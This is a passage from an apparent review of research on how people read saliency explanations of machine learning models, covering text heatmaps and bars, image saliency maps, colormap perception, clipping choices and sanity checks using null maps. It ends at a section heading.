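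One possible reason is the reference context, which the researchers chose because its predicted importance was the median of 10,001 random combinations of features. It contained a word of 24.6 characters, longer than any word they had kept when fitting the model, so the correction relied on a prediction outside the range of the data. Ratings also rose by about 0.7 points overall with the correction and fell by about 0.4 with bars. We can't call either change an error because there is no correct rating to compare it with.

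Readers may dislike bars even if bars reduce one distortion. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) reports a study of medical documents displayed with a model's attention, the internal weights it gives to words. Participants generally found bars less helpful than coloured backgrounds or changes in word brightness, although the paper describes bar length as the most perceptually accurate of the three. On a standard workload questionnaire, bars scored 49.4 for frustration, compared with 27.8 for plain text. These ratings measure how people felt about the display, so they don't conflict with the finding on word length.

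Bars also need a visible scale. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that people can estimate sizes accurately from bars but struggle to interpret the values without reference points.

### How neighbouring words affect a rating

The rank effect shows that people compare a word with the rest of its sentence. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, focused on the words on either side and asked, for example, whether the shade of "New" changes how important "York" seems.

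They used the same rating question with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. In one experiment, 64 participants saw random scores, and in another, 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model. The statistical analysis included the differences between each word's score and the scores of its left and right neighbours. It treated pairs that form a phrase, such as "ice hockey", separately from other pairs. To count as a phrase, two words had to belong to the same small grammatical unit and appear together unusually often.

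A darker neighbour could make a word seem more important (assimilation) or less important (contrast). With random scores, assimilation came from the left neighbour within the same phrase, when the rated word scored between 0.25 and 0.75. For example, if "York" scores 0.5, a dark "New" should raise its rating. Contrast came from neighbours on either side that were not part of the same phrase, so a dark "since" after "York" should lower its rating.

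Jacovi and colleagues base their explanation on psychological research. When people process something as a whole, their judgement of one part tends to move towards their judgements of the other parts, and when they focus on details, it tends to move away. For example, readers may process "New York" as a unit but "York" and "since" separately.

In the SHAP experiment, only the right neighbour within a phrase had a significant effect (p = 0.01), the one case with no significant effect in the experiment with random scores. It produced assimilation for words with low scores and contrast for words with medium scores. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. The smaller number of participants may also have hidden some effects.

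Two of the three neighbour effects with random scores were only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049). Similar patterns appeared when the researchers changed their definition of a phrase, but those checks reused the same ratings. The experiments give reasonable evidence that neighbouring words can change how people read a word's importance, but not enough for a designer to know which words to lighten or darken.

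One alternative is to highlight longer pieces of text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes highlights that link a span of words in one part of the input with a span in another. If "New York" is one span with one shade, "New" can't distort how people read the importance of "York", although neighbouring spans might still affect each other.

The 2023 experiments also show which of the earlier distortions recur. The next table covers the original shading in all five experiments.

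| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Display order | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank of the score | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capitalisation | no | yes | no | yes | no |

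Only word length had an effect every time. Jacovi and colleagues write that they reproduced the effect of capitalisation with both kinds of score, but their detailed results give p = 0.71 for SHAP. The same five researchers ran all the experiments, so a replication by another group would be very informative.

### What a rating records

Participants rate how important a word was to the model, not how dark it looks, so they may see the shade correctly and then change their answer because the word seems unimportant. One participant in the first experiment gave a full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Another called the word "it" meaningless outside its phrase but gave it a 7, apparently accepting the shading.

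Random scores partly protect against this problem. Suppose a reader ignores the shading and rates each word by personal opinion, and a model's real scores have a correlation of 0.8 with that opinion. The reader's ratings will then also have a correlation of 0.8 with the scores. If the heatmap shows random scores instead, the expected correlation is zero. Overlap between opinion and real scores is a realistic concern, since *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) reports strong agreement between the words people choose as important in a prompt and the importance measured for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini. Agreement was weaker for Llama 2.

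The strong effect of random shading therefore shows that people used it. But using random scores doesn't show why factors such as sentiment also mattered. A word like "horrible" might attract attention and look redder, or readers might think any sentiment model should use it. Random scores could even lead people to rely more on their own views, because a heatmap that highlights full stops and ignores "horrible" looks wrong.

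Word length affected ratings with shading but not with bars, which suggests that the effect came from the larger coloured area of long words. If participants had believed that long words matter more, the effect should have appeared with bars too, because the words were the same. Word frequency affected ratings under all three displays, so its effect more likely comes from the words themselves.

Some of the distortions may not be misreadings. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. That rating is wrong if importance means the word's score, but reasonable if it means importance relative to the other words. The rise in ratings over time could also reflect a change in how people used the seven-point scale rather than in how they saw the colours.

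A stronger design would divide participants into three groups and show them all the same words. The first group would rate how important each shaded word was to the model, as before. The second would rate only how dark the shading looks, and the third would see no shading and rate how important each word should be. If longer words look darker to the second group, the distortion is visual. If the third group's ratings predict the first group's ratings of equally shaded words, people are mixing their own views into their answers. Researchers could also replace the words with meaningless strings of the same length, which would keep the coloured area but remove most reasons to have an opinion.

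People may mix up the model and the text even after careful instructions. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a study of explanations for a fake-review detector, in which participants often treated an explanation as describing both the AI's reasoning and the review. One remarked that "it shows whether the review is good". Such a reader could interpret every shade correctly and still answer a different question from the one the researcher asked. Most participants also judged word highlighting negatively, though a few found it useful for a quick look.

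*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers have recently adapted highlighting methods to language models that generate text and to outputs of more than one token (a word or part of a word). With these outputs, an input word might matter a lot for one word of the answer and very little for the next. Researchers who ask people to rate an input word's importance would then have to specify which part of the output they mean, which was unnecessary when the model gave only a single label.

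### What could carry over to images

The effects of capitalisation, grammatical role and word frequency depend on language. The difference between left and right neighbours probably does too, since English readers move from left to right and group words into phrases. Word length has no direct equivalent in a photograph, but if it matters because longer words have more coloured area, a large highlighted region might seem more important than a small one with the same scores. Viewers may also judge a region relative to the strongest colour in the picture, or let their own idea of what identifies a horse influence their answer.

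Colour can also mislead readers. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026) summarises research showing that people tend to read darker, more opaque and more saturated colours as "more". The red shading in the text experiments fits this expectation because a deeper red meant a higher score, but an image heatmap that shows high scores as bright spots on black may conflict with it.

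The remedies for text are harder to apply to images. An 11-word sentence needs only 11 bars, but a photograph can have a million pixels, so bars would work only for a small number of regions. Correcting image heatmaps would require a separate model of how people misread them, with factors such as the distribution of scores and the complexity of an object's shape. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) includes both factors in the hypotheses for its image experiment.

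## Experiments on reading heatmaps over images

A photograph has too many pixels for people to rate each one, as participants did with words. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger asked more broadly whether the highlighted area fits the object in the photograph. They found that people use the shades in a heatmap and are more forgiving of a map that highlights too much than of one that highlights too little. Research on ordinary data maps deals more directly with how people turn colours into quantities, but those maps have no photograph underneath.

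### How the alignment study worked

The researchers recruited 90 people, 49 through the online platform Prolific and 41 among college students, and showed each third a different display. A binary mask shows only the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold. A contour display has five levels of curves, each joining points with equal scores, like the height lines on a hiking map. A heatmap gives every score its own colour, here from dark through red to bright yellow.

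The researchers used Grad-CAM to generate saliency maps for a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The photographs came from a part of ImageNet where annotators had traced the outline of each object. For each photograph, the researchers computed maps for the network's top five labels, plus the true label if the network had got it wrong, and then removed near-duplicates. Many of the maps were therefore for labels other than the object's own.

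The study used only maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because the researchers expected people to agree about clear cases whatever the display. To measure the fit, they set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest scores in each map. If *S* is the area above the threshold and *G* is the object, the three measures are:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S\cup G|},\qquad \text{object coverage}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \text{saliency coverage}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|}$$

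Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the measure used in the mean overlap test. Object coverage is the share of the object that the map highlights, and saliency coverage is the share of the highlighted area that lies on the object. The researchers used the two coverage measures to define three kinds of misfit. The next table gives each definition with an invented example for a 1,000-pixel object.

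| Misfit | Object coverage | Saliency coverage | Example of a highlighted area | Overlap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 4,000 pixels, 800 of them on the object | 0.19 |
| Undershoot | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | 250 pixels, 200 of them on the object | 0.19 |
| Partial | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 1,000 pixels, 500 of them on the object | 0.33 |

The overshooting and undershooting examples have the same overlap, although one map highlights most of the scene and the other highlights only a small part of the object.

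Each participant completed 60 trials, 20 for each kind of misfit. In each trial, they saw nine versions of one saliency map in a three-by-three grid, along with a larger photograph with the object outlined. The versions differed only in their settings: for masks, the threshold; for contours, the lowest score that got a curve; and for heatmaps, the scores at which the colour scale started and stopped. Participants selected every version they thought captured the object, or none. The researchers used a grid because, in early trials with one picture at a time, answers varied widely and depended on the order of the pictures.

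The instructions gave three criteria: the highlighted area should cover most of the object, stay mostly within it, and include its most characteristic parts. Participants had to pass four easy trials before starting.

### What changed people's judgements

The main measure was how many of the nine versions a participant approved. The type of display had no significant effect by itself, but it changed how much approval rose as overlap improved. The slope was 8.53 for contours, 7.96 for heatmaps and 4.36 for masks.

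These slopes describe the rise in approvals from no overlap to perfect overlap, but the limits in the table keep the overlap of every map below 0.5. Within the tested range, an increase of 0.1 in overlap added about 0.85 approvals with contours, 0.8 with heatmaps and 0.44 with masks.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people used the extra detail in heatmaps to dismiss weakly highlighted areas. In one example, a participant approved six heatmap versions of a polar bear, apparently ignoring the dimmer area around the animal and accepting a dark gap at its waist. Another participant approved only three mask versions of the same map. A mask gives every visible pixel equal weight, so viewers cannot dismiss some areas as weakly highlighted.

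Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly in approval, but participants rated contours as more mentally demanding on a standard workload questionnaire, averaging 5.6 compared with 4.97 for heatmaps.

The kind of misfit had a large effect on approval. On average, people approved 3.59 versions of an overshooting map but only 2.41 of an undershooting one. For overshooting maps, the average was 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. The researchers suggest that people tolerate a poor fit as long as the map covers the object.

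The instructions may have caused part of this preference. Two of the three criteria are met by including the object or its characteristic parts, which an overshooting map usually does. An undershooting map is only guaranteed to meet the other criterion, staying within the object.

If the preference is general, it could also affect studies in which people rank saliency methods, such as the 2026 study of labels for artworks described earlier. A method that produces broad blobs might rank well just because they include the right object.

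Two of the researchers' hypotheses failed, at least in part. They had expected the spread of a map's scores to matter differently in each display. They measured this spread by entropy, which in its standard form is:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the map at score level *k*. Entropy is low when nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1, and high when many levels are common. The effect of entropy on approval did not differ significantly between displays, but it depended on the kind of misfit. High entropy reduced approval most for overshooting maps.

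Across all maps, the slope for entropy was −0.479, with a reported margin of ±0.801, which is too uncertain to show an overall effect. In a second analysis, of the individual versions people selected, the effect was clearly negative for masks and contours. Part of this may come from how the study counts approvals. When nearly all scores are 0 or 1, the nine versions look much alike, so a viewer who accepts one has little reason to reject the others.

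The researchers also hypothesised that the complexity of the object's shape would affect judgements. They measured complexity by comparing the length of the object's outline with the length of a line stretched around it like a rubber band. Complexity did not change the effects of display or misfit, but people approved more versions when the object was more complex.

The second analysis also shows which settings people preferred. With masks and contours, they chose low thresholds for undershooting maps and higher ones for overshooting maps, which brings the visible area closer to the object. With heatmaps, the starting score of the colour scale mattered most, and widening or narrowing the range around the same midpoint made little difference.

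### What approval says about perceived importance

The answers in this study mainly measure plausibility. They are only indirect evidence of perceptual correspondence, because participants never reported how important any part of a photograph seemed. Two people could both approve a heatmap of the polar bear while disagreeing about whether its head mattered twice as much as its legs. Someone could also read a heatmap perfectly and still reject it because the network had relied on the snow.

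The comparison between heatmaps and masks is the most useful evidence about how people read heatmaps. When people could see the shades, their answers changed in the direction we would expect if they treated dim areas as less important. We don't know how much less important those areas seemed to them, or whether the difference matched the saliency scores.

Zhao and colleagues propose replacing computed overlap scores with their statistical model of people's judgements. The model would capture something about how viewers judge maps that overlap scores miss, but it would also build in their tolerance of maps that highlight too much, so a developer could raise a saliency method's predicted approval by making it highlight too much. The model also covers only the smooth maps that Grad-CAM produces, and the participants were not machine learning researchers, who might read the maps differently.

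### Which colours people read as more

Experiments on data maps test something closer to perceptual correspondence, namely which colours people take to mean larger quantities. In *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2019) showed 30 people coloured grids showing invented data on sightings of alien animals. The columns stood for times of day, and participants pressed a key to say whether there were more sightings early or late.

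A legend beside each grid showed whether darker or lighter colours meant more sightings, and the researchers varied this from trial to trial. Participants answered correctly 97% of the time, so the researchers focused on speed. If people expect darker colours to mean more sightings, they should answer faster when the legend matches that expectation.

Participants answered faster when darker colours represented larger values, but for some colour scales this advantage depended on the background. With Hot, a scale that runs from black through red and yellow to white, the advantage was the same on white and black backgrounds. With a grey scale, it appeared on white but not on black.

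Schloss and colleagues explain the difference by opacity. When a colour scale fades evenly into the background, its colours appear to vary in opacity, and people read the more opaque areas as higher values. On white, the darkest colour looks most opaque, which fits the expectation that darker means more, but on black the lightest colour looks most opaque, so the two expectations conflict.

To estimate how strongly a scale gives this impression, the researchers drew a straight line in colour space from the background to the scale's most contrasting colour. They then calculated an index, log(*z* + 1), where *z* is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the scale's colours from that line. A low index means the scale fades almost evenly into the background. The index closely predicted the differences between scales, but the researchers compared only four.

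Their second experiment tested the explanation with 30 people, using scales that each blended two of the colours black, white and blue. When the colours faded into a dark background, people were faster if light meant more. When they did not fade into the background, people were generally faster if dark meant more, though the blue-to-white scale on a black background seemed to be an exception.

Bright spots on black are therefore not always a poor choice for saliency heatmaps. In a grey heatmap that fades to black, the brighter areas look more opaque, which helps people read them as high scores. A scale like Hot lacks this advantage because its colours curve away from the straight line to black in colour space. The heatmaps in the alignment study used a scale like Hot, with bright colours for high scores.

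### Concentrated spots

A saliency map from Grad-CAM often has one or two concentrated blobs, whereas the alien grids were mostly scattered. Viewers might assume the centre of a blob is the most important place, whatever its colour. *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations* (Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments with the same kind of task.

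In the first experiment, 60 people saw maps with either a dark or a light spot. The colours of the spot meant "more" in half the trials and "less" in the other half. People were faster when dark meant more, even when the spot was light. Whether the spot was dark or light had no detectable effect.

The other three experiments had 30 people each, and the spot's colours meant "more" in 77% of the trials. The two expectations now cancelled out when the spot was light. But in the fourth experiment, which used the high-contrast Hot scale and less noise, the spot overrode the preference for dark, and people were faster when light meant more.

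The table gives the size of the main effects as partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in response times that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by other factors.

| Experiment | Colours and pattern | Faster when | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schloss, first | Hot, either background | dark means more | 0.59 |
| Schloss, first | Grey on white | dark means more | 0.52 |
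| Schloss, first | Grey on black | no significant difference | 0.10 |
| Schloss, second | Colours fade into a light background | dark means more | 0.59 |
| Schloss, second | Colours fade into a dark background | light means more | 0.42 |
| Schloss, second | Colours do not fade into the background | dark means more | 0.34 |
| Sibrel, first | Dark and light spots together | dark means more | 0.39 |
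| Sibrel, second | Dark spots | dark means more | 0.67 |
| Sibrel, fourth | Light spots, Hot | light means more | 0.38 |
| Sibrel, fourth | Light spots, Viridis (dark blue to light yellow) | no significant difference | 0.11 |

People answered faster if the spot was dark, even when the spot always meant "more", so Sibrel and colleagues recommend dark spots for the largest values. Most saliency heatmaps use bright blobs. For these, the results suggest that a clear, smooth blob is less likely to confuse people than a grainy pattern in the same colours.

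The effects are consistent but small in practice, typically about a tenth of a second. A viewer with a legend and plenty of time would probably still get the direction right. Both studies excluded some participants for making too many errors.

Without a legend, the same expectations could lead to mistakes. Schloss and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people reading maps without legends assumed that darker regions represented larger quantities. Specialists such as radiologists and neuroscientists may differ, because they often work with images in which brighter areas represent larger quantities, but neither study tested specialists.

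When Sibrel and colleagues scrambled the maps to break up the spots, people seemed to link "more" with whichever colours filled the larger part of the picture. This resembles the effect of word length in text, where longer words had a larger coloured area. The researchers call their explanation based on area speculative, since they had not designed the experiment to test it and the effect did not appear with intact spots.

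### Rainbow colours

*Visualization Methods*, the documentation for TruLens, a library that explains neural networks, lists a rainbow scale called Jet as the default for heatmaps drawn over images. Jet runs from dark blue through green and yellow to dark red, so both ends are dark. A viewer who expects dark to mean more could easily mistake the least important areas for important ones.

This does more harm in some tasks than in others. Schloss and colleagues summarise an experiment by Liu and Heer in which people judged which colours were further apart on a scale. People did best with scales that changed in hue while getting steadily lighter or darker, and worse with single-hue scales and with scales that, like Jet, had several hues but no steady change in lightness. Mi (2022) describes another comparison in which people made fewer errors with Viridis than with Jet.

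However, according to the same summary, Reda and colleagues found that scales with several hues and a reversal in lightness might be best for seeing spatial patterns. These scales may better suit someone who only wants to notice that a map has two separate clusters. Judging how much more one area matters than another is closer to the task set by Liu and Heer.

### The same scores under different clipping rules

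A designer can change a heatmap a great deal without changing its colours or the scores behind it. One common way is to choose a score *p*<sub>0</sub> to draw as black and a score *p*<sub>1</sub> to draw at full brightness. The brightness level of a score *s* between them is then:

$$L(s)=255\times\frac{s-p_0}{p_1-p_0}$$

Scores below *p*<sub>0</sub> get level 0 and scores above *p*<sub>1</sub> get level 255. The table shows the levels for an invented saliency map of 100 pixels with five different scores, without clipping and under two clipping rules. One rule clips only the top, at the 99th percentile, which is 40 in this map. The other clips both ends, at the 30th and 95th percentiles, which are 2 and 20.

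| Pixels | Score | No clipping | Top clipped at 99th percentile | Clipped at 30th and 95th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 4 | 40 | 102 | 255 | 255 |
| 15 | 20 | 51 | 128 | 255 |
| 50 | 4 | 10 | 26 | 28 |
| 30 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

Without clipping, one pixel stands out and 80 pixels look black. With the top clipped, a viewer can see that the pixels scoring 40 matter more than those scoring 20, but not that one pixel scores 100. With both ends clipped, the top 20 pixels all look the same, although their scores differ by a factor of up to five. The 30 weakest pixels disappear while the 50 just above them remain faintly visible, although the two groups differ by only two units.

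Sundararajan and colleagues tested a similar two-sided rule with five ophthalmologists. The doctors checked retinal photographs for signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They first gave their own diagnosis, then compared two heatmaps made from the same integrated gradients scores and chose the one that better supported their evaluation. Two doctors judged each image.

Across 87 images, the doctors preferred the unclipped heatmaps by about two to one. They more often said that the unclipped version missed important features, and that the clipped version highlighted irrelevant ones. The researchers conclude that they clipped too aggressively and suggest letting users adjust the clipping with a slider.

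In a second comparison, over 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines of the main regions to the clipped heatmap, again by about two to one. To make the outlines, the researchers grouped neighbouring pixels with nonzero scores, kept the groups with the highest total scores and drew only their borders. The outlines leave the retina visible but don't show which parts of a region scored highest. In 31 of the 36 cases where doctors did not prefer the outlines, they said the outlines had missed something important.

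These preferences don't show which picture the doctors read more accurately. In one clipped heatmap, the highlighting included a notch at the edge of the photograph, which has nothing to do with the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that photographs from cameras that leave this notch showed certain kinds of case more often, so the network learned to use the notch as a clue. A doctor might reasonably call this highlight irrelevant, but it could be the most important thing the heatmap shows about the network.

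### When the photograph shows through

A heatmap over a photograph also mixes two sources of brightness. With a fixed overlay opacity *a*, the level that reaches the screen is:

$$\text{displayed level}=a\,h+(1-a)\,g$$

Here *h* is the heatmap's level and *g* is the photograph's. Suppose a grey heatmap has a level of 255 over a black part of the photograph and 128 over a white part. At TruLens's default opacity of 0.5, the first area appears at about 128 and the second at about 192, so the less important area looks brighter. Raising the opacity to 0.8 gives about 204 and 153, which restores the correct order but hides more of the photograph.

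Coloured heatmaps reduce this problem because viewers can use hue as well as brightness to read them. Sundararajan and colleagues also convert the photograph to greyscale so that its colours don't mix with those of the heatmap. The photograph still makes the overlay lighter or darker, which can mislead viewers if they take darker colours to mean higher values.

Another option is to make the overlay more opaque where the scores are higher. This fits the expectation that more opaque areas represent larger values, but it covers the parts of the photograph that the viewer may want to check. Schloss and colleagues tested opacity only on plain backgrounds, so we don't know how well their findings apply to a background as varied as a photograph.

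### A test for displays

Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, offer a way to find such problems before running a user study. The basic idea is that a meaningful change in the data should change the picture in a corresponding way, and an arbitrary choice about how to store or sample the data should not change it at all. They express this in one equation:

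$$v\circ r_2\circ\alpha=\omega\circ v\circ r_1$$

Here *α* is a change to the data, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are two ways of representing data in a computer, *v* is the method of drawing and *ω* is the resulting change in the picture. The small circles mean "applied after". Changing the data and then drawing it should give the same result as drawing the original data and then changing the picture.

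Three principles follow from this. The same data should always produce the same picture, and a display that breaks this rule has a "hallucinator". Different data should produce different pictures, and a display that breaks this rule has a "confuser". Finally, a change in the data should produce a matching change in the picture. For example, reversing the sign of every score should swap each colour for its opposite. A scale with opposite colours on either side of zero does this, but a heatmap that shows only the size of the scores stays the same, so it has a confuser.

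Scaling each image to its own maximum also creates a confuser. If *c* is any positive number, then:

$$\frac{c\,s}{\max(c\,s)}=\frac{s}{\max(s)}$$

The 100-pixel map above would therefore look the same if every score were a tenth as large. How much this matters depends on the saliency method. Integrated gradients scores add up to a difference in the model's output, so if every score is a tenth as large, the highlighted pixels account for a difference a tenth as large. Grad-CAM scores don't add up this way, so their overall size has a less definite meaning and ignoring it loses less information.

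Scaling each heatmap separately can also make weaker evidence look strong. Suppose one pixel in a map scores 100 and the next highest score is 40, shared by four pixels. Scaled without clipping, those four appear at level 102 out of 255. If someone crops the top pixel out of the finished map and rescales it, the four jump to 255 and look like the strongest possible evidence, even though the model and their scores haven't changed.

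A stray high score has the opposite effect. If the top pixel rises from 100 to 400, the pixels scoring 40 drop from level 102 to 26, even though the other 99 scores have not changed. Clipping at the 99th percentile prevents this but hides the rise from 100 to 400, so the designer has to decide which change viewers need to see.

When heatmaps for a set of images share a scale, a map with scores a tenth as large as another's looks dimmer instead of equally bright. However, if the scale depends on the set's 99th percentile, adding images can change how every existing map looks. A scale fixed in advance avoids both problems but may leave weak maps almost black.

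The equation can show that two sets of scores produce different pictures, but not that a person will notice the difference. In the 100-pixel map without clipping, a viewer would probably see levels 5 and 10 as the same black, even though they are different numbers in the image file. Kindlmann and Scheidegger intend their method to be used alongside user studies. A simple study would be enough here, in which researchers show people two heatmaps whose scores differ by a known amount and ask whether they can see any difference.

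## Testing whether people see signal in meaningless heatmaps

Someone who can tell which of two areas is brighter may still see a pattern where there is none. Researchers can test for this without first deciding the correct reading of each area, by showing people null maps, which reflect nothing a model has learned.

### Where null maps come from

There are three common ways to make a null map. The first is to replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and run the saliency method as usual. The second is to shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a shirt may be labeled "boot", and train a network on them. The third is to take a finished saliency map and move its scores to random positions.

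| Source of the null map | What is lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | The structure of the photograph and the effects of the network's design |
| Random labels | The real relation between images and labels | Whatever the network used to memorise the false labels |
| Shuffled scores | The position of every score | The number of high, middling and low scores |

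Random weights give the cleanest null map, because a network trained on random labels has still learned something. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks on random labels until they reproduced those labels for more than 95% of the training images, although they did no better than guessing on new images. A heatmap from one of these networks could accurately show how it memorises, but it can't show which features identify a boot.

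Adebayo and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks that started from random weights could remove noise from a picture after training on that picture alone. Heatmaps from untrained networks might therefore reveal something about the networks' design, though not anything learned from data.

### Edges that survive randomisation

The 2018 paper used null maps to test saliency methods, not viewers. In the main experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. After each stage they recomputed the heatmaps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and compared them with the originals.

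Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. This method traces gradients back through the network but discards the negative ones. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, also failed.

The results for integrated gradients, and for a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird was still recognisable in the maps after they had randomised several blocks of the network. When they ranked the pixels by the absolute value of their scores, the old and new rankings remained similar, but when they kept the signs, the correlation between the rankings dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

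An invented example with four pixels shows how both results can be true. Each pixel's score is its brightness multiplied by a gradient of +1 or −1, and randomising the weights changes only the signs.

| Brightness | Score from the trained network | Score from the random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The rank correlation between the two networks' maps is 0.2 with the signs and exactly 1 without them. A heatmap that shows only magnitude would look identical for both networks, because both maps copy the photograph's brightness. For the same reason, an untrained network's map can appear to show an object when the baseline is black.

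Methods that don't multiply by brightness can also pick up outlines. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a very small network that slides one three-by-three filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel away from the border is:

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

Here *l* is the network's output, *w* holds the nine filter weights, and *a* is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it isn't. In an even area such as a clear sky, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of ones and zeros, so they get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The heatmap from a random filter will therefore often trace the edges in the photograph. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but don't prove it.

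They warn that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one, and that people who see highlighted edges risk confirmation bias. These warnings are plausible, but the researchers based them on their own inspection of the maps and on computed similarity measures. They recruited no viewers, so the paper shows that meaningless maps can resemble real ones but not how often people confuse the two.

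Their choice of display may also have made the null maps more convincing. They scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1, which removes any difference in overall strength between maps from trained and untrained networks. They acknowledge that this hides the sum of the integrated gradients scores, but contend that it doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. That claim also needs testing, because if a random network's scores were much smaller, its map would look almost black on a scale shared with the trained network's map.

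### Later disputes over the test

The 2018 results concern the saliency methods of that time, and some researchers responded by changing the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the LRP method with a modified version. With LRP, the structure of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, while the modified version removed much of it. The paper also reports that multiplying pixels by gradients left a handwritten 3 visible in the map of a network trained on randomised data, and that a modified version of that method removed the digit.

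Other researchers questioned the verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero after the researchers randomised only the last layer. This fits the 2018 result with signs included, so the two papers disagree more about which comparison matters than about the facts. The comparison without signs is closer to what people see when a heatmap shows only magnitude.

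A more basic objection is that the outcome depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the 2018 conclusions may be artefacts of the image sets. For example, if a picture contains only the object, trained and untrained networks may both highlight it. The digits with scattered noise described earlier pose the reverse problem, because a good network's map for those images should look random.

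Passing the test also proves little, because a method that returned fresh random noise each time would produce different maps before and after randomisation, and so would pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, where uninformative maps easily score well. Researchers still use the test, and some read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation for a new image classifier and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, although low similarity shows at most that the map depends on the weights.

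All these arguments are about faithfulness, but they are useful for a study of viewers because they show which null maps are hard to recognise. A map from an untrained network that keeps the outline of the bird is a much harder test than one that looks like static.

### Why shuffled pixels are too easy

Shuffling the scores is the easiest way to make a null map, but if the saliency method produces smooth maps, the shuffled map is easy to tell from the real one. The soft blobs of a Grad-CAM map, for example, turn into random noise, so people could pick out the real map every time without knowing anything about the network or even looking at the photograph.

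*Map LineUps* (Beecham, Dykes and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same problem in geographical maps that colour each district by a value such as income. Neighbouring districts usually have similar values, so a map with shuffled values looks implausible, and an analyst learns very little from rejecting it. The paper proposes decoys in which nearby values are also similar.

They measure this likeness with a statistic called Moran's *I*:

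$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(z_i-\bar z)(z_j-\bar z)}{\sum_i(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

Here *z* is the value in each of *n* places, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is larger for places that are close together. Values of *I* near 1 mean that similar values cluster, 0 means no spatial pattern, and −1 means that neighbours tend to be opposites. In a row of six pixels where only adjacent pixels count as neighbours, all with equal weight, the scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 give an *I* of 0.6, while 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives −1. Both rows contain the same scores, so a null map that matches only the number of high and low scores can look very different from the real one.

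How closely a meaningless heatmap must match a real one depends on what differences people can notice. Beecham and colleagues showed 361 crowdworkers pairs of maps and asked which was more clustered. Each correct answer made the next pair more alike, and each wrong answer made it less alike, until performance settled. The difference people needed to tell the maps apart depended on how clustered the maps were to begin with, was larger when the districts had irregular shapes, and varied a great deal from person to person.

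Those thresholds may not apply to heatmaps over photographs, where there are no district borders and the image shows through. A null heatmap should still be about as smooth as the real one. A network with random weights can often provide this because the same saliency method draws both maps, but a match isn't guaranteed. Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected when the network had learned random labels, and viewers might notice that difference.

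### Hiding the real display among decoys

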